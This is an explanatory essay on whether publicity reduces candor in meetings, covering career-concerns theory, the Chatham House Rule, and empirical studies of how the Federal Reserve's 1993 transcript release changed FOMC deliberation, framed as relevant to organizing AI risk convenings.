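# Does publicity reduce candor in meetings? The evidence and what it implies for AI risk convenings

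## Publicity, candor and the reasons an audience might change what people say

Committees, expert panels and legislatures differ widely in how much they let outsiders learn about their discussions. Some broadcast them, some publish a summary without names, and some release nothing. The usual argument for closed meetings, which is much older than AI, is that people speak with more candor when no outside audience is listening. *Candor* means saying what one believes in a meeting, including doubts, half-formed ideas and disagreement. *Publicity* covers any arrangement by which people outside the meeting learn what the participants said, at once or later. Organizers of AI risk convenings (invitation-only meetings of researchers, companies, officials or funders on dangers from AI) have to choose how much publicity to allow.

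### Madison, Greenspan and Bentham

The delegates who drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 met behind sealed doors and windows in the Pennsylvania State House, according to Rakove (2026) in *The Invention of American Constitutionalism*. James Madison, a delegate whose notes remain the best source for the debates, defended that secrecy in a conversation on April 19, 1830, which Sparks recorded in his *Journal*. Madison said that the members' opinions were varied and crude at the start, and that they needed long debate to form a common view. Members who had taken public positions would have felt obliged to keep them for the sake of consistency, but in a closed meeting nobody felt bound to an opinion he no longer believed. Madison thought that a public convention would never have adopted any constitution.

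Madison argued that an audience would have made it harder for delegates to change their minds after first stating a view, not that it would have made them lie. He was also judging his own success forty-three years later, with no public convention to compare it with. George Mason, a fellow delegate, favored secrecy for a different reason. He thought outsiders would misread parts of the plan before they could see the whole.

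Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, made a similar case to the House Banking Committee in 1993. Members of Congress wanted fuller disclosure from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve group that sets US interest rates. Greenspan warned that if participants had to worry about their half-thought-through notions becoming public, the record would be "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*). In written testimony of October 13, Greenspan (1993) predicted that open meetings, tapes or transcripts would make FOMC meetings "nearly unproductive", and that releasing a transcript after a delay would reduce this effect but not remove it.

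Not all of Greenspan's reasons concerned candor. He also said that the committee would lose confidential information from foreign central banks and private firms, and that members would avoid unconventional ideas for fear of moving markets. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between secrecy that keeps information from third parties who could use it to do harm and secrecy that exists because observation itself makes an adviser serve the public worse. Withholding a foreign central bank's confidential figures is an example of the first. The second covers an economist who would keep quiet about a doubt in public to avoid looking foolish. Delaying publication by several years removes most of the market problem but does much less for the economist, who may still be looking for jobs when the transcript comes out. Greenspan was also defending his institution against a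 bill he opposed on nearly every point, so his forecast was a hypothesis from a well-placed witness with a stake in the outcome.

The Supreme Court relied on the same intuition in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Watergate case, when it wrote that people who expect an audience "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The Court based this claim on "human experience" and cited no study.

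The classic case for publicity is a 1791 essay on the procedure of political assemblies by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The essay, included in *Works of Jeremy Bentham*, devotes a chapter to publicity, directly after the general considerations. Its best-known line, quoted on the site WIST, is that secrecy "is an instrument of conspiracy" and so has no place in the system of a regular government. Bentham saw the public as a permanent judge. He argued that being watched disciplines the members, and that seeing their conduct gives the governed confidence in them. He allowed exceptions. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth* describes one from his designs for the Sotimion, a residence for unmarried pregnant women, where concealment was meant to protect the residents from harm.

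The modern version of his argument is that officials work harder and behave better when outsiders can check on them. Even the European Central Bank, which Hansen and colleagues rank as the least transparent of the large central banks, has endorsed this argument in principle. *Open versus Closed Deliberation* (2021), a chapter of *Secret Government*, defends closed deliberation among legislators, provided that someone outside can hold them to account and participants are selected according to particular rules.

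### The parts of publicity

An organizer makes several separate choices about publicity, and a rule that is strict on one can be loose on another. Madison and Bentham disagreed about publicity as if it were a single choice.

The participants in a meeting are an audience for one another under every publicity rule, whether or not there is also a gallery that reacts at once or a transcript whose readers react later. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser 2018) models committee members who care about their reputation with one another. The planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion shows how strong this audience can be. President Kennedy's advisers discussed the plan in secret, yet several kept serious reservations to themselves. The historian Arthur Schlesinger admitted that he hesitated to object because the others might think it presumptuous for a college professor to contradict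 the heads of major government institutions. Greater secrecy would not have removed that worry, because it was about the other people in the room.

The next choice is whether to keep a verbatim record. A record can protect speakers, though they usually see it as a threat. Madison told Sparks that Alexander Hamilton had given him a written plan of government at the Convention, perhaps so that Hamilton could refute false reports. Years later, when a report spread that Hamilton had wanted a president for life, he denied it in writing and cited the plan as proof that he had proposed a three-year term. The plan actually had the president serve during good behavior, and Madison attributed Hamilton's mistake to memory.

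Publicity can also involve *attribution*, the linking of a remark to the person who made it. A committee can publish what was said without attribution and still publish how each member voted. Before 1993, the FOMC published an account of each meeting shortly after the next one, without saying which member had voiced which view. It did publish each member's vote by name, with reasons, and Greenspan pointed to those votes when critics complained that members escaped accountability.

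Finally, publicity can be delayed. Madison told Sparks that nothing of his would be published until after his death, so the Convention's secrecy was in effect a very long delay. Prat notes that all of the more than thirty countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still making a decision, and that Sweden, which has the oldest such law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has implemented it. Since late 1993 the FOMC has published verbatim transcripts that name each speaker, after a five-year lag.

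The Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute, is the best-known arrangement for separating content from names. Participants are "free to use the information received", and may publish it immediately, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else who attended. This makes the Rule the standard example of a *non-attribution rule*. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* dates the Rule to 1927 and gives its original aim as anonymity for speakers. An older wording also barred participants from disclosing that they had received the information at that meeting. The Estonian think tank ICDS still prints that wording in *The Chatham House Rule*, but the current text has dropped the condition, so participants may now say which meeting a remark came from, but not who made it.

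According to its code, Chatham House holds most of its own meetings on the record and applies the Rule to only a small proportion of them. It has a stricter category, "off the record", for information that nobody may publish. It intends the Rule for people who may feel constrained by a perceived allegiance, such as to an employer, a party or a government, and says that routine internal meetings are very unlikely to need it. It advises organizers to put the agreement in writing and to read the Rule out or send it in advance. Chatham House can expel a member who breaks the Rule at one of its own events, but it accepts no responsibility for breaches elsewhere, so other organizers who use the Rule must enforce it themselves.

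### Career concerns

In economic theory, an audience might change what people say because of *career concerns*, meaning that speakers care what outsiders will conclude about their ability or loyalties. A good reputation may bring a speaker a better job or simply the pleasure of being seen as an expert. The theory's predictions depend on what speakers can do to impress the audience and how much they know about their own ability.

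If she can impress it by working harder, publicity helps. In Bengt Holmström's model, outsiders see a worker's results imperfectly and infer ability from them, so the worker puts in effort to look able. Hansen and colleagues give the condition for the effort $a_t^*$ she chooses in period $t$:

$$g'(a_t^*) = \sum_{s=1}^{\infty} \beta^s \, \frac{h_\varepsilon}{h_t + s\,h_\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, $\beta$ is the weight she gives to the future, $h_\varepsilon$ is how clearly outsiders see her output, and $h_t$ is how much they already know about her. She works harder when outsiders see her output more clearly, but less hard when she has a long track record, because one more good performance hardly changes a settled opinion. Publicity should therefore improve preparation, especially among newcomers. This is the *discipline effect*. *Information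 acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012) derives a version for groups, in which transparency makes members work harder and correct decisions more likely. How much this matters in practice depends on how underprepared members would otherwise be. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, treat it as secondary at the Federal Reserve, where members have large staffs and the decisions are important enough to command attention anyway.

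Publicity can reduce candor when the audience judges the opinion itself. *Conformity* means moving one's stated view toward the group, its leader or the expected answer, against one's own information. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that advisers who are unsure of their own expertise tend to herd, because each wants to avoid being the only one who was wrong. Prat showed that an adviser with nobody to copy can also be tempted to conform.

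Suppose an adviser must recommend A or B, and observers think there is a 70 percent chance that A is right. Half of all advisers are able, meaning their private information always points to the right answer. The other half have private information that is no more accurate than a coin flip. No adviser knows which kind she is.

If everyone reports honestly, advisers say A in 60 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). Able advisers who say A make up 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of all cases, so an adviser who says A is able with probability 0.35/0.60, or 0.58. An adviser who says B is able with probability 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. This is lower because able advisers say B only when it is right, which is 30 percent of the time, while the coin-flippers say it half the time.

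An adviser whose information points to B should believe B. Advisers' information is right three times in four on average, which outweighs the initial odds against B and makes the probability that B is right, given what she has seen, 0.225/0.40, or 0.56. But observers put the chance that she is able at 0.375 if she says B and 0.58 if she says A, so she will say A if she cares mainly about her reputation.

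Every other adviser in her position does the same, so advisers stop reporting honestly and everyone recommends A. That recommendation is right 70 percent of the time, while honest advice would have been right 75 percent of the time. Observers also lose the ability to tell good advisers from bad, since all of them give the same answer.

Suppose instead that observers eventually learn the truth. An adviser who turned out to be right is able with probability two-thirds, and one who turned out to be wrong is certainly not able. The adviser whose information points to B can now expect observers to put her chance of being able at an average of 0.56 × 0.67 = 0.375 if she says B and 0.44 × 0.67 = 0.29 if she says A, so she does better by being honest. In this example, that holds as long as the chance of the truth coming out exceeds about 71 percent.

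Prat distinguishes between seeing advice and seeing its consequences. He proves that the more likely observers are to see the consequences, the safer it is for them to see the advice. His example is a health system reform, whose provisions everyone can read immediately but whose effects take years to appear.

Advisers may ignore their own information even when observers later learn the truth. In another of Prat's examples, able advisers always recognize one state of the world but do no better than chance in the other. Whatever happens, recommending the action that suits the recognizable state makes an adviser look at least as good as recommending the alternative, so advisers ignore their information and are right half the time. If observers saw only whether the adviser had been right, and not what she had recommended, advisers would follow their information and be right five times in eight.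 Prat cites one real-world finding that fits: American pension funds, whose investors question managers about strategy, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. Other differences between the two kinds of fund could easily explain the gap.

Fox and Van Weelden add in *Costly transparency* that visible outcomes can do harm when some mistakes are worse than others. In the example above, suppose that wrongly choosing B is twice as bad as wrongly choosing A. The public would then want the adviser to choose A even when B is somewhat more likely to be right, but an adviser whose reputation depends on being right would still choose B.

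### Committees, names and posturing

Most meetings include more than one expert. Suppose two advisers of this kind sit on a committee, outsiders read both opinions, and again nobody learns the truth. If the advisers agree, outsiders judge each to be able with probability 0.6. If they disagree, they cannot both be able, and the probability falls to 0.33 for each.

With names attached, observers who lean toward A give the member who said A a 0.47 chance of being able and the member who said B a 0.20 chance. Without names, the two members share the loss of reputation equally. The table shows how this affects a member whose information points to B, when observers expect honest reports and the other member reports honestly.

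| What outsiders learn | Expected reputation if she says B | Expected reputation if she says A |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser's opinion, never the truth | 0.375 | 0.58 |
| One adviser's opinion, later the truth | 0.375 | 0.29 |
| Two opinions with names, never the truth | 0.375 | 0.55 |
| Two opinions without names, never the truth | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Removing the names cuts the reward for conforming from 0.17 to 0.04. Some reward remains because a visible split still reflects on everyone present. This partial reduction is about the strongest support for a non-attribution rule in career-concerns theory, and it assumes that outsiders cannot guess who said what.

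Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, model a committee whose members do not know how able they are and want to avoid a visible split. Visser and Swank quote Lawrence Roos, a former FOMC member, on how a "young, career-oriented president who's got a family to feed" moderates his opposition. The wish to appear united can also distort the decision, even though outsiders see only the decision itself. Suppose a project should go ahead only if every member privately thinks it good. Approval then implies that the members agreed, while rejection may mean they disagreed. Approval therefore makes them look better, so they lean toward it even when they should reject the project.

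*Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) also finds that members still care about their reputations behind closed doors, because outsiders who cannot see individual votes judge each member by the group's decision. But it finds a different effect on decisions than Visser and Swank do. If a reform needs a supermajority, members of a secretive committee vote against it more often, and transparent committees are more likely to pass it. The paper also concludes that secrecy combined with the right voting rule may produce better decisions than openness. Much of the disagreement between the two models arises because Levy assumes that members know their own ability, while Visser and Swank assume they do not.

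Advisers who know their own ability may engage in *posturing*, taking a harder or more distinctive position than they hold in order to impress an audience. Suppose that, in the single-adviser example, each adviser knows whether she is able or weak. Able advisers report what they see. Weak ones know that their information is worthless and ought to say A, which is right 70 percent of the time. But if they all did, only able advisers would say B, so saying B would be more impressive. Some weak advisers therefore start saying B. The process settles when they say it 30 percent of the time, because both answers then carry the same reputation. Their advice is now right 58 percent of the time instead of 70. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen find in a more general setting that experts who know nothing about their own ability conform, while those who know a good deal about it may exaggerate their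 information to seem confident.

Career concerns can also help even when members make no extra effort. In a model by Iaryczower and colleagues, members with policy biases suppress them to look competent and impartial. Publicity strengthens the effects career concerns already have, and these vary by committee, so theory alone cannot settle whether Greenspan or Bentham was right.

### What counts as evidence

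Nobody can observe candor directly, because records don't contain the doubts that members keep to themselves. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as how often members disagree, how many questions they ask, how widely they take part, or how accurate the group's decisions are.

Formal votes are a poor measure of candor, and *voiced dissent*, meaning disagreement expressed in discussion, is much closer to it. Visser and Swank cite a count of FOMC votes from 1966 to 1996 in which only 8 percent were dissents, although members disagreed a good deal in discussion. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) calls this pattern disagreement without dissent and attributes it to the power of the chair, whose preferred policy final decisions have followed very closely. Because votes can hide disagreement, Meade and Stasavage coded what FOMC members said about the chair's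 proposal separately from how they voted.

If voiced dissent falls after a committee starts publishing transcripts, the members may be conforming, or they may have prepared better and found that they agree. They may also have moved the argument to a *pre-meeting*, an unrecorded conversation where the real discussion happens before the recorded meeting. If speeches contain more statistics, members may have prepared more or may be reading more from scripts.

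The theory suggests a way to separate career concerns from everything else that changes over time. Outsiders know least about newcomers, so newcomers should react most to publicity. Hansen and colleagues point to a consistent finding from a study of stock analysts, in which those with less than three years of experience strayed less from the consensus forecast than their seniors did. Researchers can make the same comparison for committees when there is a *natural experiment*, here a rule change that the people under study did not choose, which allows a comparison of behavior before and after. In a *difference-in-differences* analysis, they then test whether junior members changed more than senior ones, which cancels out anything, such as a recession, that affected both groups alike.

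Accuracy is the measure that matters most for decisions, but measuring it requires a known right answer. Researchers can build one into a laboratory experiment. Central bank decisions don't come with one, so Iaryczower and colleagues use a model of how members vote to estimate how often each member recommended the policy that suited the state of the economy.

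## The Federal Reserve's 1993 transcripts and how its meetings changed

Researchers could eventually test Greenspan's forecast because the FOMC lost its privacy within weeks of his testimony. The test could be unusually detailed because the Federal Reserve (the Fed) turned out to have kept a nearly complete record of what members had said when they thought no outsider would read it.

### The committee and its hidden archive

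The FOMC's 19 participants are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board, including the chair, and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only twelve vote at a time. These are the governors, the president of the New York Fed and four of the other regional presidents, who rotate each year. The US president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them. Each regional bank's directors choose its president, subject to the governors' approval.

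The committee meets eight times a year. Under Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006, each meeting had two main discussions. In the economic discussion, staff presented their forecast, members questioned them, and each member then gave a view of the outlook. Members had spent weeks gathering information for this, and Greenspan said fairly little. In the policy discussion, a staff official set out several options without recommending one, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, and the others responded before the vote.

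Hansen and colleagues argue that an audience should affect these two discussions differently. A member can write her account of the economy in advance, so knowing that others will read it may lead her to prepare it better. But she has to respond more or less on the spot to a proposal from Greenspan, the most powerful person in the room, so any tendency to conform should appear in that discussion.

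Staff had taped the meetings since the mid-1970s to help them write the minutes. They typed a nearly verbatim transcript of each meeting and later recorded over the tapes. Members believed that no such record survived, unaware that staff had archived a copy of every transcript.

Henry Gonzalez, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Banking Committee, brought the archive to light. He was angry that the Fed told the public so little while sensitive information leaked to the markets. The Texas Observer (1994) reported testimony that decisions from at least 11 of 32 FOMC meetings had leaked to the *Wall Street Journal*. Gonzalez had little support from his own party. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* says that President Clinton wrote to him in September 1993, warning that his bill might undermine market confidence in the Fed, and that other influential House Democrats also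 opposed it.

Most members learned about the archive on a conference call on October 15, 1993, while preparing for another hearing before Gonzalez's committee. Greenspan had given written testimony against releasing transcripts two days earlier. He was evasive with the committee at first, but the Fed soon offered to release edited transcripts after five years. Gonzalez called the offer unacceptable, but the Fed went ahead with it. From the November 1993 meeting onward, members assumed that the public could eventually read every word they said.

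### What changed in 1993, and what else changed with it

Closed meetings rarely leave a record that would let anyone check whether people spoke more freely in them. The change at the FOMC is a natural experiment because transcripts exist from before and after it, with the same chairman, many of the same members and the same order of business. The members neither requested nor expected the change, and Congress forced it on them for reasons unrelated to how they debated.

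Before the transcripts, the committee already published unattributed accounts of its meetings and members' votes by name, so it did not go from secrecy to openness. The transcripts added each speaker's name and exact words, after a long delay. The comparison therefore resembles an organizer's choice between a non-attribution rule and a delayed on-the-record transcript. It cannot separate any effect of the names from that of the verbatim record.

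The start date is also unclear, because some members already knew about the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues list four who found out earlier in 1993: regional presidents Boehne and Melzer and governors Mullins and Angell. Iaryczower and colleagues list all but Angell, and note that Melzer later testified that he had known since 1989. If these members were already watching their words, comparing behavior before and after November 1993 would understate the effect of the transcripts. When Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the four, most of the estimated effects grew.

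The FOMC at first committed only to publishing old transcripts, and the five-year delay gave it time to decide about new ones. In July 1994, a subcommittee recommended publishing those too. Hansen and colleagues date the formal decision to February 2, 1995, although Iaryczower and colleagues put it a year earlier. Members probably thought publication was very likely throughout this period. When Hansen and colleagues left out all the meetings from July 1993 to July 1994, most of their results about members' behavior held.

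Other changes at about the same time are harder to account for, and a simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 would attribute their effects to the transcripts. On February 4, 1994, the Fed publicly announced a policy change for the first time. The Clinton administration appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, including the economists Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a paper that may have made discussion narrower and more technical at all central banks. The FOMC also held 16 conference calls about monetary policy in the four years before the change in transcript policy and 5 in the four years after.

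### Disagreement with Greenspan

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the 1993 change to test candor, asking whether members became less willing to disagree aloud with Greenspan. They used a dataset that Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, had built by reading the transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997. For each member at each meeting, Meade recorded whether the member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a lower or higher one, which produced 1,205 voiced preferences. Meade also recorded reactions to the proposed "bias", the part of the decision that indicated which way rates were more likely to move next.

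Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal after 1993, even when controlling for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. The working paper behind their article, *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), reports the same pattern for both the interest rate and the bias. Iaryczower and colleagues, who coded meetings from 1970 to 2008, estimate that disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among regional presidents.

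In one of two checks on their interpretation, Meade and Stasavage looked at formal votes. The Fed published these by name both before and after 1993, so the transcripts should not have affected them, and the votes did not change. This is some evidence that members had not simply come to agree with Greenspan more often, since formal dissents should then have fallen too. It is not a strong check, because only 7.5 percent of the 732 formal votes in Meade's data were dissents, or about 55 in nine years, so a moderate fall would have been hard to detect.

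They also found that members became less likely to speak against a proposal and then vote for it. This adds little to the main result, because if voiced dissent falls while votes stay the same, members must be switching sides less often.

The switching matters for candor, though, because it was one way to influence the committee without breaking ranks. Meade, in *Revision to "The FOMC"*, suggests several reasons for it. Many public dissents could weaken the Fed as an institution, and the chair has to defend decisions before Congress. A member might also voice a preference at one meeting to influence the next. Meade cites a similar pattern on the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where a study found that the justices' dissent rate was 40 percent in their private conferences and 9 percent in their published decisions.

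Meade wrote the revision to correct an error that two other economists, Francisco Ruge-Murcia and Alessandro Riboni, had pointed out. The 2005 article had put voiced disagreement about the interest rate at around 30 percent. The correct figures are 19.3 percent for participants without a vote and 11.8 percent for those with one. The combined rate is about 15 percent, half the original estimate. People who cite 30 percent as the Greenspan committee's hidden rate of disagreement are repeating the error.

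Meade says the conclusions of the 2005 article stand, but the correction does not cover the 2008 study. The mistake was probably in the published table and not in the underlying codes, because the only change Meade reports to the dataset is the addition of a variable left out by accident. Hansen and colleagues used the same codes to estimate how likely members were to go along with Greenspan. Their results imply a figure above 80 percent, which fits the corrected rate much better than the original one. If the codes were sound, the correction does not affect the 2008 finding that disagreement fell.

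The gap between voters and non-voters also remains after the correction, but it is not good evidence that having a public vote makes people more cautious. All the governors vote, so the non-voters are always regional presidents, and Iaryczower and colleagues find that presidents disagree with the chair more often than governors do.

The main weakness of the 2008 study is that it has no comparison group of members unaffected by the transcripts. Meade and Stasavage controlled for economic conditions, but they could not rule out other changes around 1993 as explanations for their results.

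### Longer speeches and fewer exchanges

Hansen and colleagues tried to address this problem, and they looked for better preparation as well as lost dissent. They studied meetings from four years before the change to four years after it. To avoid confusing changes in behavior with changes in membership, they limited the main analysis to the 19 people, including Greenspan, who were serving when the news about the transcripts broke.

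Some of their measures are simple counts of each member's words, separate statements, questions and cited figures. To measure what the speeches were about, they used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as words about inflation or trade. The model represents each speech as a mixture of these groups, or topics, in proportions estimated from the speaker's words.

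They first compared each member's average before and after November 1993, controlling for recessions, economic uncertainty, meeting length and the number of participants with doctorates. In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30 percent more words (roughly 400, up from 310) and cited 45 percent more figures (about six, up from four). Members made 16 percent fewer statements (one fewer than the earlier average of 6.3) and asked 29 percent fewer questions (about 1, down from 1.4).

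This looks like a move from conversation to prepared speeches. Meade and Stasavage had also noticed prepared statements replacing off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions. In the economic discussion, where members already came with prepared remarks, members cited 53 percent more figures but did not ask significantly fewer questions or make significantly fewer statements. So the loss of exchange was concentrated in the part of the meeting where members had to respond to one another.

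Some of the fall in statements may come from editing of the transcripts. Staff began lightly editing speakers' words with the 1994 meetings, according to the Federal Reserve's archive page *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*. Removing one short interjection per member would produce the whole measured fall. Editing is much less likely to explain the extra 90 words or the extra figures.

Hansen and colleagues found no change in dissent on average, using an indirect measure. They first identified which of their 40 topics best separated the members Meade had coded as disagreeing with Greenspan from the rest. They found ten such topics in the policy discussion, including economic growth, economic weakness and two that concern a member's position relative to Greenspan's. They then used each member's mix of topics to estimate the probability that the member agreed with Greenspan. This probability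 barely changed after 1993, shifting slightly toward more dissent. The measure depends on what members talked about, so it could miss a member who discussed the same subjects as before but no longer drew an awkward conclusion from them.

### Newcomers compared with veterans

Averages like these still include the effects of the business cycle, Taylor's paper and everything else that affected the whole committee. Hansen and colleagues therefore ran a difference-in-differences analysis that compared newcomers, on whom career concerns should weigh most, with veterans. The equation for member $i$ at meeting $t$ is:

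$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta E_{it} + \phi (T_t \times E_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the behavior being measured, such as the number of statements. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for the member's own habits, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected all speakers at that meeting equally, such as a uniform change in editing. $E_{it}$ is the number of years the member has worked in the Federal Reserve System, $T_t$ is 1 after November 1993 and 0 before, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much the effect of an additional year of experience changed when members began to expect publication.

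Members' experience clustered in two groups about twenty years apart, so Hansen and colleagues express their results as the difference between members twenty years apart in experience. For statements in the policy discussion, $\phi$ was 0.082, which means that after the change a newcomer made 1.64 fewer statements relative to a veteran than before (20 × 0.082). They report this as 34 percent of the earlier average, but it is only 26 percent of 6.3, the average they give elsewhere in the paper, so the percentages for newcomers are best treated as approximate.

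| Behavior | Average change, all members | Additional change for newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: figures cited | +53% | +48% |
| Economic discussion: share of talk on data topics | no clear change | +24% |
| Policy discussion: words | +30% | no clear difference |
| Policy discussion: statements | −16% | −34% |
| Policy discussion: questions | −29% | −52% |
| Policy discussion: figures cited | +45% | +78% |
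| Policy discussion: estimated probability of not dissenting | no clear change | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers cited more figures and spent more of their time on data, as the discipline effect predicts. Their choice of subjects also moved further from the committee's average, so they were not simply adding statistics to what everyone else was saying. The figures may come from a member's staff as much as from the member, but the committee hears the additional information either way.

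Newer members became less engaged in the policy discussion. They spoke about as much in total as veterans did, but they made fewer, longer statements and asked far fewer questions. They also covered a narrower range of subjects. On one of three measures of similarity, their subjects became significantly closer to the committee's average.

Most members went along with Greenspan most of the time, so the 3.5 percent increase in the probability of not dissenting, about 3 percentage points, was a larger proportional drop in dissent. If members disagreed about 15 percent of the time, as in Meade's corrected figures, newcomers' dissent fell by about a fifth relative to that of veterans.

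This estimate is fragile. With a 70-topic model, which fits the transcripts better than the 40-topic one, the effect drops to 1.3 percent and is no longer statistically significant. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's hand-coded record of disagreement in the same analysis, newcomers again dissented less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two studies' findings on dissent are therefore not fully consistent. Meade and Stasavage found that dissent fell on average in the hand-coded record, but the topic-based measure does not show this. Hansen and colleagues used the topic-based measure and found a fall among newcomers, which is not clear in the hand-coded record. The hand-coded record has three categories and may be too coarse to detect small shifts among 19 people, while the topic-based measure may miss what speakers concluded. Still, a large and general loss of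 dissent should have appeared in both. Newcomers' withdrawal from discussion is a larger and steadier result, although people who ask fewer questions are not necessarily hiding disagreement.

Hansen and colleagues also checked whether newcomers and veterans were already drifting apart before 1993. They ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis on the meetings from January 1988 to October 1993 as if the change had happened in October 1990. Only one effect was statistically significant, on the number of words in the policy discussion. But newcomers' use of figures in the economic discussion rose by 47.5 percent relative to veterans' after the imaginary change, almost exactly as much as after the real one. The estimate was too imprecise to be significant, and Hansen and colleagues treat it as noise. Even so, it weakens the most direct evidence for the discipline effect. Newcomers' attention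 to data topics is better evidence, because it moved in the opposite direction in the placebo test.

In the same test, newcomers' statements and questions fell relative to veterans' after the imaginary change by about half as much as they did after the real one. Neither result was significant, but part of newcomers' withdrawal from the policy discussion may have begun before anyone expected publication. The estimated probability of not dissenting showed no earlier trend.

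The equation removes each person's fixed habits, but not the effects of a change in the 1990s that affected Fed insiders and outsiders differently, such as a fashion for more technical argument that outsiders took up faster. This matters because Hansen and colleagues count years as Fed staff as experience, so the veterans include career insiders, while the newcomers had more often built their careers elsewhere. A placebo test can only partly address this problem. Greenspan's individual meetings with governors before FOMC meetings are another possible explanation for the results, but it looks weak, because the main results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the regional presidents.

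### Did newcomers become more informative?

Discipline should make a newcomer's remarks more informative, and conformity should make them less so. To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics each member raised came up later in other members' remarks. They reasoned that people take up a speaker's topics more often when the speaker tells them something useful.

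Their method resembles PageRank, the algorithm that ranks a web page highly when other highly ranked pages link to it. For each pair of members, they compared the subjects that one raised in the economic discussion with the subjects that the other raised later in the policy discussion. They then calculated each member's influence $w_i$ from:

$$w_i = \sum_j M_{ij} w_j$$

$M_{ij}$ is the similarity between member $i$'s earlier subjects and member $j$'s later ones, scaled so that the weights add up to one. A member is influential if influential people later talk about the same subjects. Hansen and colleagues also calculated influence from one meeting to the next by comparing policy discussions, because a former governor, Laurence Meyer, had said that decisions developed over at least a couple of meetings. They calculated influence on Greenspan separately, since the committee rarely if ever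 adopted a policy he opposed.

After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on the committee within a meeting rose by 2 to 7 percent, depending on how Hansen and colleagues measured similarity, and their influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent. The rise in their influence on Greenspan within the same meeting was significant on only one of the three measures, and only weakly. A placebo test for 1990 found no significant effects. Hansen and colleagues conclude that newcomers' remarks carried more information than before, and that the discipline effect was therefore at least as strong as the conformity effect.

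This conclusion relies heavily on the influence measure, but a newcomer can influence what colleagues discuss without being right about it. A colleague who raises the same subject may be correcting the newcomer, and subjects can spread through a committee because they are fashionable or because the figures sound impressive.

Conformity alone could raise measured influence. If a newcomer starts to stick to the subjects that Greenspan and the committee return to at every meeting, her remarks will match what they say next time, and her measured influence will rise although she has only followed them. The results don't rule this out. Newcomers' gain in influence from one meeting to the next was largest on the same similarity measure that showed them moving significantly closer to their colleagues in the policy discussion. The within-meeting results are less open to this objection, because they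 start from the economic discussion, where newcomers' subjects were becoming less like everyone else's, but they provide little evidence about influence on Greenspan.

Hansen and colleagues advise central banks to publish prepared statements, where an audience encourages effort, and to be wary of publishing free debate, where it encourages conformity. They cite the Bank of England's rules as an example. They are less confident about the net effect of publicity, and do not claim that American interest-rate decisions improved after 1993.

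## Whether the Federal Reserve's deliberation and decisions got worse

FOMC members could have challenged Greenspan less often after 1993 and still reasoned and set interest rates as well as before. An objection helps a committee only when it raises something the others have missed. Several researchers have therefore used the transcripts to judge how well members argued and, in the most ambitious case, how good their advice was.

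### Reasons given, before and after

The political scientists Gardner and Woolley define deliberation as reasoning on the merits of a policy. To measure it, they compiled a dictionary of words and phrases that speakers use when they reason, then calculated the share of sentences containing at least one of them in every FOMC transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share was 14.3 percent before the 1993 change and 18.6 percent after it.

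Gardner and Woolley don't attribute the rise to publicity, although it seems to support Bentham. The share started to climb almost exactly when Greenspan became chairman in August 1987, six years before anyone expected publication. When they allowed for who was chairman, the state of the economy, members' length of service and several other things, releasing the transcripts had no significant effect in either direction, but the chairmanships of Greenspan and his predecessor, Paul Volcker, did. They conclude that the five-year delay was enough to protect deliberation.

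They also looked for signs of stiffness. Members used fewer contractions right after the change, but this mostly wore off. They still addressed one another by name, and the speaker changed as often as before.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Hansen and colleagues' finding of fewer statements and far fewer questions in the policy discussion. Gardner and Woolley counted over whole meetings, which may have hidden a loss in one part of them. Their dictionary also doesn't distinguish a debate from a series of speeches, since a member who reads out a well-argued text scores as highly as one who answers a colleague's objection. So their count is good evidence that members kept giving reasons, which Greenspan had doubted they would, but weak evidence that they kept responding to one another.

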